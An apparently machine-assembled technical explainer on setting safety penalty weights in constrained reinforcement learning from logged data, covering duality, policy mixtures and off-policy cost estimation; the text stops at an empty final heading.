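# Choosing safety penalty weights from logged data before a policy is deployed

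## What is a safety weight, and why set it from logged data?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by scoring the results. The trained program follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training shifts those probabilities towards actions with higher total scores. Where some outcomes are harmful, designers often use a reward for doing the task and a separate cost for causing harm or breaking a rule. A safety weight, written λ, is the number that training multiplies each cost by before subtracting it from the reward. A small λ favours policies that do a good deal of harm for a little more reward, while a very large λ can produce a policy that does almost nothing.

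Engineers usually find the safety weight λ by trial and error. They train policies with several weights, run each policy, and keep the weight that gave acceptable behaviour. This is harmless in a simulator, but running an untested policy in a hospital or on a road can hurt people. The alternative is to choose λ from logged data, a fixed record of past situations, actions, rewards and costs.

### From a cost limit to a penalised reward

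An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a hospital stay or a drive. Let R be the total reward in an episode and C the total cost. The designer names a cost budget κ, the highest expected cost per episode that the deployed policy may have. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in its standard form:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ,

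where E stands for the average over the episodes that the policy would produce. The technical name for such a task is a constrained Markov decision process.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a budget of 5 admits both a policy with a cost of 5 in every episode and one with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 500 in the hundredth. To limit how often violations occur, a designer can set C to 1 for any episode with a violation and to 0 otherwise. E[C] is then the probability of a violation, and κ becomes a tolerated violation rate, α. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires a cost of exactly zero.

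Most training algorithms accept a single number at each step and have no place for a separate limit. The usual way round this comes from Lagrange's method for constrained optimisation, which folds the limit into the objective:

L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ).

With λ fixed, the term λκ is the same for every policy, so maximising L amounts to training on r − λc, the reward at each step minus λ times the cost at that step. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, spread the budget over the steps as well and train on

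r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ).

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that multiplies rewards and costs once for each step they lie in the future. The discounts 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so an allowance of (1 − γ)κ at each step has a discounted total of κ. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 5, the allowance is 0.05 per step.

Because the logs hold r and c separately, a designer can compute r′ for any λ without collecting new data. The designer can then use the same logs to train a separate candidate policy for each weight, such as λ = 0, λ = 1 and λ = 5. Producing these candidates takes only computing time, but knowing which of them to trust is much harder.

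### Why the number means nothing without its units

λ is an exchange rate, so many units of reward for one unit of cost. Take an invented delivery robot that earns 10 points a parcel and records a cost of 1 for each collision. Driving carefully it delivers 8 parcels a day with 0.1 collisions on average, and driving fast it delivers 10 with 0.6. The fast policy earns 20 more points and causes half a collision more, so training prefers the careful policy once λ exceeds 40. If the designer counts parcels instead of points, the threshold drops to 4. If the cost is repair bills at 500 euros a collision and the reward stays in points, the threshold is 0.08. The robot, the parcels and the collisions are the same in all three cases.

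Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a penalty coefficient in deep learning "has no meaning on its own" and that a value that suits one task may fail on another. A cost budget is in the same units as the harm. A hospital committee can debate whether one serious event per thousand stays is tolerable, but it has no comparable way to debate λ = 2.5. Ramirez and colleagues add that raising a stated limit openly relaxes it, whereas lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning. That is a good reason to fix the budget κ first and then choose λ to meet it.

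Rescaling rewards or costs helps somewhat in choosing λ. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a way to make the tuning of an automatically adjusted λ independent of the relative scales of reward and cost. Chemingui and colleagues clip extreme rewards and shrink the rest so that the reward per step is at most 0.9. This gives λ a rough meaning: at λ = 5, one unit of cost cancels more than five steps of the best possible reward. But a single value still doesn't suit every environment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) divides costs by their standard deviation in the training data and still sets the upper limit on its multiplier separately for each simulated environment.

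### Five weights on a simulated drone

Much of the evidence on offline safety methods comes from one benchmark, DSRL (Datasets for Safe RL), which covers 38 simulated tasks in robot control, navigation and driving. Liu and colleagues collected its more than 75,000 logged episodes by training policies under a range of safety limits and recording their runs. Researchers train on these logs alone, then score the resulting policy by running it in the simulator.

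In one of the tasks, DroneCircle, a drone earns reward for flying fast and smoothly around a circle and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone. Chemingui and colleagues trained a policy at each of five fixed weights and measured what each policy did. They label the weights only as arms 0 to 4, but the values are probably 0, 0.5, 1.12, 2.5 and 5. Those numbers appear in an example grid elsewhere in their appendix, and their method for building grids uses a budget of 5 as its reference point.

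| Weight λ (probable) | Normalised reward | Cost as a multiple of the budget | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 18.18 | 90.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 16.52 | 82.6 |
| 1.12 | 0.55 | 2.47 | 12.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0 |

The budget in this table is 5, so the last column is the multiple times 5. Normalised reward is scaled so that 0 is the lowest return on record for the task and 1 is the highest. A budget of 5 is strict by the benchmark's standards, since *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives 10, 20 and 40 as the usual limits for this family of tasks.

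Raising the penalty weight from 0 to about 0.5 barely changed the drone's behaviour. At 1.12 most of the cost was gone, but it was still two and a half times the budget. At 2.5 the cost was zero, and doubling the weight to 5 only lowered the reward by another 0.08. A designer couldn't have predicted these effects from the weights alone, and would have deployed an unsafe policy by guessing 1 or an overly cautious one by guessing 5.

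Choosing a weight was no easier with a looser budget. At a budget of 40, the best fixed weight that stayed within the limit earned 0.52 and used 8 per cent of the budget, while the next lighter weight earned 0.82 and exceeded the budget by 88 per cent. Chemingui and colleagues' own method, which adjusts λ during training, earned 0.65 within the budget. These results come from a single task, and the paper doesn't report how much the fixed-weight results varied between repeated runs. The exact weight at which the drone becomes safe is therefore very uncertain, though chance is a much less likely explanation for so large a difference between neighbouring weights.

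Every figure in the table comes from flying the drone. Chemingui and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a fixed λ would typically need "online validation data or environment rollouts" (a rollout is a run of the policy). In their main experiments, they fly each trained policy for twenty episodes. At that rate, the five policies in the table would incur about 3,700 units of cost over a hundred episodes, compared with 500 for a policy exactly on budget. In a simulator, this harms no one. If each unit were a dangerous drop in a patient's blood pressure, the search for a safe weight would do more harm than many unsafe policies.

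Tuning a penalty is tedious in other fields too, but checking the result there is usually harmless. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for the coefficient that would make at least half of a neural network's parameters zero. The search took seven full training runs, and after each one the experimenter only had to count the zeros. A safety cost can't be observed until the policy has acted. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) identify this as the key difficulty of the offline problem in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, because evaluating a constraint normally requires running the policy, which can't be done offline.

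### The settings that move with λ

The same λ can produce a safe or an unsafe policy, depending on at least four other training settings.

The discount factor γ determines how much a distant harm counts. At γ = 0.99, the value Chemingui and colleagues use, a violation 100 steps ahead counts for 37 per cent of its full size. At 0.95 it counts for only 0.6 per cent, so a λ that was large enough before may do nothing to prevent slow-building harm. DSRL adds up an episode's cost without discounting, so the budget applies to discounted cost in training but undiscounted cost in the final score.

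Offline algorithms also pull the policy towards the actions in the logs, because predictions about untried actions are unreliable. A strong pull can override the safety weight. Xu and colleagues argue that if the logs mix safe and unsafe conduct, a policy that has to match them closely may be unable to meet the cost limit. Liu and colleagues tested the extreme case, plain imitation, on the benchmark. Policies that copied the full logs had average costs of 2 to 3.5 times the limit in each of the three simulator families. Policies that copied only the safe episodes averaged under the limit in two of the three families, but earned less reward in all three. A weak pull lets the policy reach situations whose cost can't be estimated from the logs.

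Stopping time matters because, in most of the tasks that Chemingui and colleagues plot, cost falls steadily over the 100,000 training steps. A policy stopped early would therefore be more dangerous than one trained for longer at the same λ. Network size probably matters too, because a small network may be unable to represent a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe actions, but they used 256 units throughout, so their results don't show whether it does.

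So the designer is choosing a combination of settings. Five weights and three values for each of the other four settings make 405 candidates, and the designer must judge the cost of each.

### Choosing without running anything

The offline procedure replaces each live run with a calculation on the logs. In outline it has six steps.

1. Split the logs into one part for training, one for comparing candidates and one that stays sealed until the end. The split should keep whole episodes together, and preferably whole patients or vehicles, since steps from the same source resemble each other and would carry information across the divide.
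2. Train one candidate policy for each combination of settings, recomputing r′ for each λ.
3. Estimate the reward and cost of each candidate. The logs show what followed from the actions of the behaviour policy, which is whatever doctors, drivers or older software were in charge at the time. Off-policy evaluation is the general name for methods that infer from such records what a different policy would have earned or cost.
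4. Choose the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is below κ, with a margin for error.
5. Test that one candidate on the sealed data. A typical test computes an upper bound on the policy's expected cost, built so that the true value exceeds it with probability at most δ, say 5 per cent. The candidate passes if the bound is no higher than κ.
6. Deploy the candidate if it passes. If it fails, refuse, and leave the existing practice in place.

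The sealed test is still needed after step 3 because choosing a candidate by its estimate favours those whose estimates are low by luck. Suppose all 405 candidates were over budget, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of an estimate below κ. About twenty would still look safe, and step 4 would pick one of them. The sealed test avoids this bias because its data played no part in the choice.

Returning no λ is a legitimate result. It may mean that every candidate is unsafe, or only that the logs contain too little data to establish that any of them is safe. In either case the designer has no grounds for deployment, but a procedure that must always return some λ will return one anyway.

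### No live trials, or a few guarded ones

In the strict version of the problem, the chosen policy first acts when it is deployed. Many real projects allow some supervised use before full deployment. For example, a nurse can approve each dose before it is given, or a safety driver can sit behind the wheel for the first few hundred kilometres. Liu and colleagues list safe adaptation from a few live episodes among the field's open problems.

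Kwon and colleagues show how such episodes could set the weight. Their method, A-Lag, starts from a policy trained on recorded histories and makes each action less likely in proportion to its predicted cost, scaled by a multiplier λ. After each live episode, it raises λ by a fixed fraction of any cost above the budget, or lowers it by a fraction of any shortfall, and keeps it between zero and a preset maximum. Across five simulated environments, A-Lag lowered the average cost per episode compared with the same kind of policy without it, but it also lowered the final reward in four of them. Kwon and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee that the budget will be met. The multiplier also starts at zero and rises only after an episode goes over budget, so there is no added protection against the first such episode, even where going over budget means an injury.

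A few live episodes can reveal a large error in an offline estimate, but they are unlikely to reveal rare harm. A policy that causes a violation in one episode out of a hundred will get through ten episodes without one about nine times in ten. A guard that intervenes during the trial can also distort the record. Xue and colleagues describe robot trials in which an outside intervention halts the robot whenever it nears an obstacle. The log then ends in a state that counts as safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision moments later. Unless the designer counts each intervention as a cost, the guarded trial will understate the harm the policy would do alone.

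## Can one weight meet a given cost budget?

If the designer knew the exact expected reward and cost of every policy, then under fairly mild conditions some λ would match the best policy within the budget κ. But that policy may be a random choice between two others, one of which is far over budget.

### The weight as a price

Training at a fixed λ ≥ 0 looks for the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian, L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ). The maximum, d(λ), is an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy within budget, because such a policy has E[C] − κ ≤ 0 and so its L is at least its expected reward. The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that gives the lowest upper bound. For any one policy, L is a straight line in λ, so d(λ), the maximum over all these lines, is convex. This makes the search over λ easy in principle, even when the search over policies is hard.

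The duality gap is the distance between the lowest ceiling and the best reward within budget. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved that this gap is zero when rewards and costs are bounded, policies may randomise freely over actions, and at least one policy costs strictly less than the budget (Slater's condition). Their proof uses the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each pair of situation and action. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and for any weighted average of two policies' shares, there is a policy with exactly those shares. Each combination of reward and cost on the straight line between two policies' results therefore belongs to some policy, so the best reward, plotted against the budget, never curves upwards.

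The slope of that plot is the optimal λ. If it is 0.75, a slightly larger budget would add 0.75 units of reward for each extra unit of cost. If a larger budget would not increase the best policy's reward, λ is zero. Complementary slackness, written λ(E[C] − κ) = 0, means that at the optimum either the policy uses the whole budget or λ is zero. The drone policy that used 8 per cent of a budget of 40 fails this condition because its weight was positive and most of the budget was unused, so it was not the best available.

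Slater's condition also limits how far the search over λ has to go. Take any policy with reward R₀ and a cost C₀ below κ. At the optimal λ its score can't exceed the best reward within budget, call it R*, so

λ ≤ (R* − R₀) / (κ − C₀).

If existing practice is within budget, the logs give R₀ and C₀ directly, and the highest reward the task allows can replace the unknown R*. For example, if existing practice earns a reward of 4 at zero cost, the maximum reward is 10 and the budget is 4, then the optimal λ is at most 1.5.

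### When a weight and a budget are equivalent

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, state the link between the two numbers as a proposition. For every positive λ there is a budget with the same optimal policies, and for every budget there is such a λ, on three conditions:

- The set of policies is convex, meaning that it contains every random mixture of its members.
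- Some policy costs strictly less than the budget.
- The budget binds, so that removing it would allow a higher reward.

Every penalty weight λ corresponds to a budget. The policy that is optimal at λ is also optimal for a budget equal to its own cost, because any policy with more reward and no more cost would score higher at λ. Finding a weight for a given budget is harder because it requires a zero duality gap, which convexity and Slater's condition guarantee. If the budget doesn't bind, the weight is zero.

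A budget of exactly zero, which some designers want, breaks Slater's condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero. There may then be no finite λ that meets the budget. For example, if the best reward grows like the square root of the cost near zero, training at weight λ settles on a cost of 1/(4λ²), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. Le and colleagues suggest loosening the limit by a tiny amount to restore the condition. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train to a limit somewhat stricter than the real one, so that learning errors do not push the policy over the real limit. Both adjustments require a budget that allows some cost.

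The zero gap also depends on scoring each policy in one definite environment. A cautious designer may want the limit to hold in the worst of several environments that fit the logs. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is positive when a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and zero when it is known exactly. A designer who plans for the worst case therefore can't assume that some λ will match the budget.

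### How a search over λ skips the best policy

Suppose there are only three policies and the budget is 4. Policy A has reward 10 and cost 8, B has reward 4 and cost 0, and C has reward 6 and cost 3. C is the best single policy within budget. The table gives each policy's score, which is its reward minus λ times its cost.

| λ | A | B | C | Search returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | A |
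| 0.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | A |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.75 | A or B |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | B |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | B |

C beats B only when λ is below 0.67, and beats A only when λ is above 0.8. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a finer grid of weights would not help. On a plot of reward against cost, the straight line from B to A has a reward of 6.25 at a cost of 3, and C lies just below it with a reward of 6. If C had earned a reward of 6.5, any weight between 0.70 and 0.83 would have selected it.

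An even mixture of A and B earns 7 at a cost of 4. The lowest upper bound from the dual problem is also 7, reached at λ = 0.75, where the best score is 4 and λκ adds back 3. The best single policy within the budget earns 6, so there is a gap of 1, which allowing mixtures closes. This example violates only the convexity condition of the proposition's three.

Even with mixtures allowed, setting λ to 0.75 does not guarantee the right one, because A, B and every mixture of the two tie at that weight, and an algorithm that maximises the score may return any of them. Le and colleagues prove that the best policy within budget is among the top scorers at the matching λ, but this does not mean that training will find it.

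*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which such ties make even the correct weights useless for training. The task amounts to a robot watching two rooms joined by a corridor. From the corridor it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it may stay or go back. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and otherwise maximize its time in the corridor. Tossing a coin at every choice solves the task, with a third of the time spent in each place. Suppose each step in the corridor earns a reward of 1, and each step in a room earns that room's weight. If the weights differ, the best-scoring policy abandons the room with the lower weight. If they are equal and below 1, the robot spends half its time in the corridor, which leaves less than the two thirds required for the rooms. If they are equal and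 above 1, it stays in one room for good. If both are exactly 1, which is the correct setting, every policy gets the same score, so training can't distinguish policies that meet the requirements from those that don't.

The proposed remedy is to make λ an input to the policy and keep adjusting it during use, raising the weight of any room where the policy has spent too little time. If the run continues forever, the share of time spent in each room meets its requirement with probability one, and the reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the size of the adjustments. But a designer can never freeze λ and keep the current policy. The method also requires observing the relevant totals during use, and its long-run guarantee does not cover the first hundred episodes.

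A designer who wants C has to select it another way. The six-step procedure in the previous section would choose C if it were among the candidates, since it compares estimated cost with κ directly instead of ranking by score. Changing another setting, such as the stopping time, might make C a candidate. Penalising only the excess over the budget would also work, because the scores would then be 10 − 4λ, 4 and 6, and any λ above 1 would select C. But ordinary training on r − λc can't use this penalty, because the excess of an average over the budget is not a sum of per-step amounts.

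### What a mixture does in use

Le et al. and Hong et al. both run a mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. With the even mixture of A and B, half the episodes have an expected cost of 8, twice the budget, and the other half have a cost of 0. If each episode is a hospital stay, half the patients are treated under a policy that the hospital would have rejected as its only policy.

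Paternain and colleagues' result means that a single randomised policy can reproduce the mixture's expected reward and cost. In each situation, it takes A's action or B's, with probabilities that depend on how often each policy reaches that situation. It can switch between the two within an episode, which may spread the harm differently. However, it does not cap the cost of any one episode.

In the drone results, two neighbouring fixed weights gave policies that cost about 75 and about 3 per flight, against a budget of 40. Using the higher-cost policy on 51 per cent of flights and the other on the rest would, by simple averaging, give a cost of 40 and a reward of 0.67, slightly more reward than Chemingui and colleagues got from adjusting λ in training. However, about half the flights would still use a policy that costs nearly twice the budget.

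Choosing between policies A and B by coin toss for each episode is acceptable when costs from different episodes add up and the same party bears them, as with fuel, machine wear or repair bills. Suppose every run of A costs exactly 8 and every run of B costs exactly 0. Over 1,000 trips, an even mixture has an expected total cost of 4,000 with a standard deviation of about 126, so the randomness makes little difference to an operator who pays the total. Mixing is not acceptable when each episode involves a different person, or when one high-cost episode does damage that ten low-cost ones can't offset.

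In those cases the limit should apply to each episode. The designer can switch to the 0-or-1 cost described earlier and count any episode total above 4 as a violation. If C's runs also cost exactly 3 each, only A violates the limit, and it does so in every episode. The scores for A, B and C become 10 − λ, 4 and 6, so every λ above 4 returns C. In this example, the new definition of cost protects individual episodes and lets a search over λ find the best policy. The policy does need to know the running total within an episode to tell when the next unit of cost will cross the limit. If the designer tolerates some rate of violations, a mixture of policies can again be the best choice. At α = 5 per cent, it is best to run A in one episode out of twenty and C in the rest, for a reward of 6.2.

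Some harms, such as a collision or a fatal dose, call for a limit at every moment. A single λ can't express this, because the Lagrangian would need a separate weight for each state (each situation the policy can be in). FISOR, one of the methods that Chemingui and colleagues compared with their own, drops the cost budget and tries to restrict the policy to actions from which it can remain safe. Its average cost still exceeded a budget of 5 in two of eight simulated tasks, reaching two and a half times the budget in one of them. FISOR has to learn from the logs which actions are safe, so a strict limit in training does not guarantee strict safety in use.

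### Several limits at once

With more than one kind of harm, each cost has its own budget and weight, and the Lagrangian subtracts a term for each. If a grid tries five weights per cost, each added cost multiplies the number of candidates by five, so the 405 candidates counted earlier for one cost become 2,025 with two costs and 10,125 with three.

With a single limit, the designer doesn't need a grid search. With exact training, the cost of the winning policy never rises as λ rises, so the designer can repeatedly halve the interval that contains the right weight. Ten halvings narrow a range of 0 to 5 to a width of about 0.005. This doesn't work with two limits, because a heavier weight on one cost can increase the other. In a simulated racing task where Le and colleagues limited both braking and distance from the lane centre, only about a tenth of the policies from a grid search met both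 limits.

The costs were also sensitive to single steps in λ. The A-B-C example shows how this can happen. At λ = 0.749 the search returns A, with a cost of 8, and at 0.751 it returns B, with a cost of 0. A's lead at 0.749 is only 0.008 units of score, so a tiny error in the learned values could reverse the choice. An abrupt change can also be an artifact of a coarse grid of weights. A finer grid might have found drone policies with costs between 75 and 3.

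If the jump in cost is real, the designer should keep the policies on both sides of it, because the best mixture combines them. Two policies are always enough for one cost limit, and m limits require at most m + 1. The mixing proportions are calculated from each policy's estimated cost, so an error in those estimates makes the mixture's actual cost differ from the budget.

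## How is an untried policy's cost estimated from logs?

Off-policy evaluation (OPE), the third step of the offline procedure, can estimate a candidate policy's cost in two main ways, by reweighting the logged episodes so that together they resemble the candidate's, or by fitting a model to the logs and using it to predict the cost. Researchers developed most of these methods to estimate reward, and the formulas apply to cost unchanged. However, underestimating cost can lead to harm, whereas underestimating reward means only a missed opportunity.

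### Reweighting the logged episodes

Importance sampling counts each logged episode according to how much more or less likely it would have been under the candidate. If the behaviour policy took the logged action with probability 0.5 and the candidate would take it with probability 0.9, the ratio for that step is 1.8. The product of these ratios over the whole episode is its importance weight, W. The environment responds to a given action with the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel and the designer doesn't need to know them. With N logged episodes, the estimate is

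E[C] ≈ (1/N) Σ W C,

where the sum runs over the episodes.

This estimate is right on average if the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take, and if the designer knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Software can store these probabilities with each decision, but a hospital's records of its doctors' decisions don't include them, so the designer has to estimate them. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) points out that this estimation biases the result. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that poor estimates of the behaviour policy made importance sampling less accurate than simple prediction methods.

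Two changes to the formula reduce its noise. An action at step 8 can't affect a cost at step 3, so per-decision importance sampling multiplies each cost only by the ratios up to its own step. If W_t is the product of the ratios up to step t, the estimate becomes

E[C] ≈ (1/N) Σ Σ_t γ^t W_t c_t.

It is still unbiased, but the gain is small when the harm comes at the end of an episode. The other change is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

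E[C] ≈ Σ W C / Σ W.

The weights average 1 in the long run, but in a single set of logs their sum can be far from N. The self-normalised version divides by that sum instead of N, which keeps the estimate within the range of the logged costs but introduces a bias that shrinks as the logs grow. Of the four variants Voloshin and colleagues tested, the one with both changes tended to do best.

Importance sampling can fail completely on long episodes. Le and colleagues tried the per-decision version on a simulated racing car, with a candidate policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. Once the logged action differs from the candidate's, the importance ratio is zero, and so is every later weight in that episode. With episodes of up to 469 steps, the method typically estimated the policy's constraint cost as 0, which would mean flawless driving. The errors were still large when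 they used a slightly random version of the policy.

### What 10,000 logged episodes are worth

A hypothetical infusion pump either raises or holds a patient's dose at each of ten hourly decisions. The logged policy made each choice by coin toss. The candidate policy would raise the dose with probability 0.9 every hour, so the ratio of candidate to logged probability is 1.8 for each logged raise and 0.2 for each logged hold. An episode with ten raises has the largest possible weight, 1.8¹⁰ or about 357. On average, one logged episode in 1,024 has ten raises, so 10,000 episodes contain about ten of them, which carry about 35 per cent of the total weight.

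The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of direct observations of the candidate that would be as informative as the reweighted logs. Because the weights average 1, it is roughly N divided by the mean squared weight. For one step of the pump, the mean squared ratio is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. Over ten steps it is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141, so the 10,000 logged episodes are about as informative as 71 episodes run under the candidate.

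The table gives the same calculation for other candidates and longer episodes, again with 10,000 coin-toss episodes in the logs.

| Candidate's chance of raising the dose | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6,756 | 4,564 | 1,407 |
| 0.75 | 1,074 | 115 | below 1 |
| 0.9 | 71 | below 1 | below 1 |

Candidates trained at different λ depart from the logged behaviour to different degrees, so the same logs may provide as much information as thousands of episodes for one candidate and almost none for another. A designer can limit this loss of information during training by penalising a candidate for moving away from the policy already in use, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) do in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Their penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For small changes,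 the variance of the logarithm of each step's ratio is about twice this divergence, so a stronger penalty keeps the weights closer to 1.

A small effective sample size also makes an underestimate more likely than an overestimate. With twenty hourly decisions, about two thirds of the candidate's episodes would contain 18 or more raises. Ten thousand coin-toss episodes contain two such episodes on average, and about 13 per cent of the time they contain none. Importance sampling is right on average only because an occasional set of logs gives an enormous overestimate that offsets many underestimates. The designer has only one set of logs, so the errors don't average out. An effective sample size computed from that set can also be too high, because the calculation can't include heavily weighted episodes that are missing from the logs.

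### Predicting cost with fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which Le and colleagues introduced, avoids multiplying ratios. It learns a function Q(s, a), the total discounted cost to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the candidate from then on. The procedure is:

1. Start with an arbitrary prediction, such as Q₀ = 0 everywhere.
2. For each logged step, with its situation s, action a, cost c and next situation s′, compute the target y = c + γQ₀(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the candidate would take in s′. If the candidate acts at random, average over its possible actions.
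3. Fit a new function Q₁ to these targets by regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the newest function in place of Q₀, for K rounds in all.
5. Average the final Q over the logged starting situations, using the candidate's first actions.

After one round, the function predicts the cost of the current step. Each further round adds the next step, so the predictions for earlier decisions gradually come to include the cost of later harms they led to. FQE doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, and it can combine a record of how one patient reached a high dose with a record of what happened to another patient at that dose.

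But linking records doesn't add observations, so with the ten-hour pump, the risk after ten raises is still estimated from about ten patients. A smooth function fitted to thousands of unharmed patients at lower doses may also underestimate the risk at the top dose. FQE's output also depends heavily on its settings, such as the type and size of the function (Miyaguchi, 2022, *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*).

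Le and colleagues proved a limit on the error of FQE. With enough logged steps, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimate − true cost| ≤ √γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × [√β (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) c_max/√(1 − γ)],

where c_max is the upper limit on the recorded cost. The other terms stand for different sources of error:

- Coverage enters through β, which compares how often policies could bring about each situation and action with how often the logs contain them. A perfect match gives 1. If no situation is ever more than L times as likely as in the logs, and the behaviour policy takes every action with probability above 1/M, then β is at most LM. If a policy could reach something that the logs can never contain, β is infinite and the limit is useless.
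- The function-class error, d, is the worst error that remains when the best function of the chosen type has to reproduce one round of exact targets. More data doesn't reduce it, but a more flexible function may.
- The sampling error, ε, comes from having finitely many logged steps. Halving it takes roughly four times as many, and a more flexible function needs more data for the same ε.
- The horizon enters through the factor in front. This is about 30 when γ is 0.9 and about 995 when γ is 0.99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large one.
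- The last term is the error from stopping after K rounds. With γ at 0.99 and costs of at most 1, it takes nearly 2,000 rounds to bring its contribution below 1.

Suppose γ is 0.99, L is 2 and M is 8, so β is at most 16. Even with no function-class error and unlimited rounds, the bound allows an error of about 4 in the total cost when ε is 0.001, which is most of a budget of 5. The theorem shows what makes FQE unreliable, but it doesn't give a designer a number to compare with κ, because β and d can't be determined from the logs alone. Le and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the function-class error is impossible in general, and they set it to zero when they analyse their full training method. Computable confidence bounds need other tools, which are described with the test of the chosen weight.

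### Running the candidate in a learned simulator

A designer can also use the logs to train a model of the environment, which predicts the next situation and the cost from the current situation and action. The designer runs the candidate policy in the model many times and averages the cost. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) reports that such estimators often use probabilistic neural networks, which predict a distribution over next situations instead of a single one, and that this improves their performance in complex control tasks.

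Small errors in the model can matter a great deal. Tangri and Calliess give a limit for a simulator that has the right cost function but the wrong dynamics:

|true cost − simulated cost| ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) × [ε₀ + γε_T/(1 − γ)].

Here c_max is the highest cost per step, ε₀ is the error in the probabilities of the starting situations, and ε_T is the average error in the probabilities of the next situation. Both errors are total variation distances, the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. With γ at 0.99, costs of at most 1, no error in the starting situations and an average error of 0.001 in the next situation, the formula allows an error of up to 9.9 in the total cost. This is a worst case, but the formula doesn't show whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates the cost. If the simulator makes dangerous transitions too rare, every candidate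 policy will look safer than it is.

Le and colleagues had this problem with the racing car. They compressed each image into 32 numbers and trained a recurrent neural network, on a separate set of logs, to predict what would come next. The network had difficulty predicting even a few steps ahead. Running more episodes in an inaccurate simulator doesn't correct the model's errors, so a million episodes may give a precise but wrong estimate.

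### Correcting a prediction with weights

A doubly robust estimator starts from a predicted cost and uses importance weights to correct it. The prediction can come from FQE or a learned simulator. If V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the candidate's actions, the estimate is

E[C] ≈ (1/N) Σ {V(s₀) + Σ_t γ^t W_t [c_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)]}.

The term in square brackets is the prediction error at one step, which is the step's observed cost plus the predicted cost from the next situation onward, minus what the model had predicted. In a one-step task, suppose the model predicts a violation rate of 2 per cent for the candidate, and the reweighted logs show 3 percentage points more violations than predicted. The corrected estimate is then 5 per cent. The estimate is unbiased if either Q or the weights are exact, because the corrections average zero when Q is exact, and exact weights make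 them remove the error in Q on average, however bad the model is.

A doubly robust estimate can be very noisy on long episodes because the importance weights still multiply the prediction errors. It is less noisy than plain importance sampling when the predictions are good, but a violation the model did not predict can still dominate the result if it occurs in a heavily weighted episode. One variant, MAGIC, uses importance weights for the early part of an episode and the model's predictions for the rest. It combines estimates that switch at different points, using the data to decide how much each estimate counts.

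### Weighting situations instead of episodes

The product of ratios grows with the length of an episode because it tracks the whole sequence of actions. But the expected cost depends only on how much discounted time the candidate spends on each pair of situation and action. If w(s, a) is that share divided by the pair's share of the logs, then

E[C] ≈ 1/(1 − γ) × the average of w(s, a)c over the logged steps.

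This is a stationary-distribution ratio, or occupancy ratio. It helps more when the effects of past actions fade quickly. If the pump's drug cleared within an hour, earlier raises would not affect the patient's situation. The ratios would then be 1.8 and 0.2 however long the treatment lasted, and 10,000 logged patients would be worth about 6,100 for estimating each hour's cost. If the drug builds up, nine raises put the patient in a situation that coin tosses rarely produce, and the ratio for a tenth raise is again about 357.

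The logs don't contain these ratios, so the designer has to learn them, and errors in the learned ratios bias the cost estimate. In tests by Voloshin and colleagues, a method of this kind was highly competitive on long episodes in small tasks where a table could hold every situation. With images as input, it could do worse than other prediction methods because it needed a good measure of similarity between situations, which was hard to choose. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) presents a way to learn the ratios without assuming that the chosen functions can reproduce each round of targets exactly.

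### Which estimator is most accurate?

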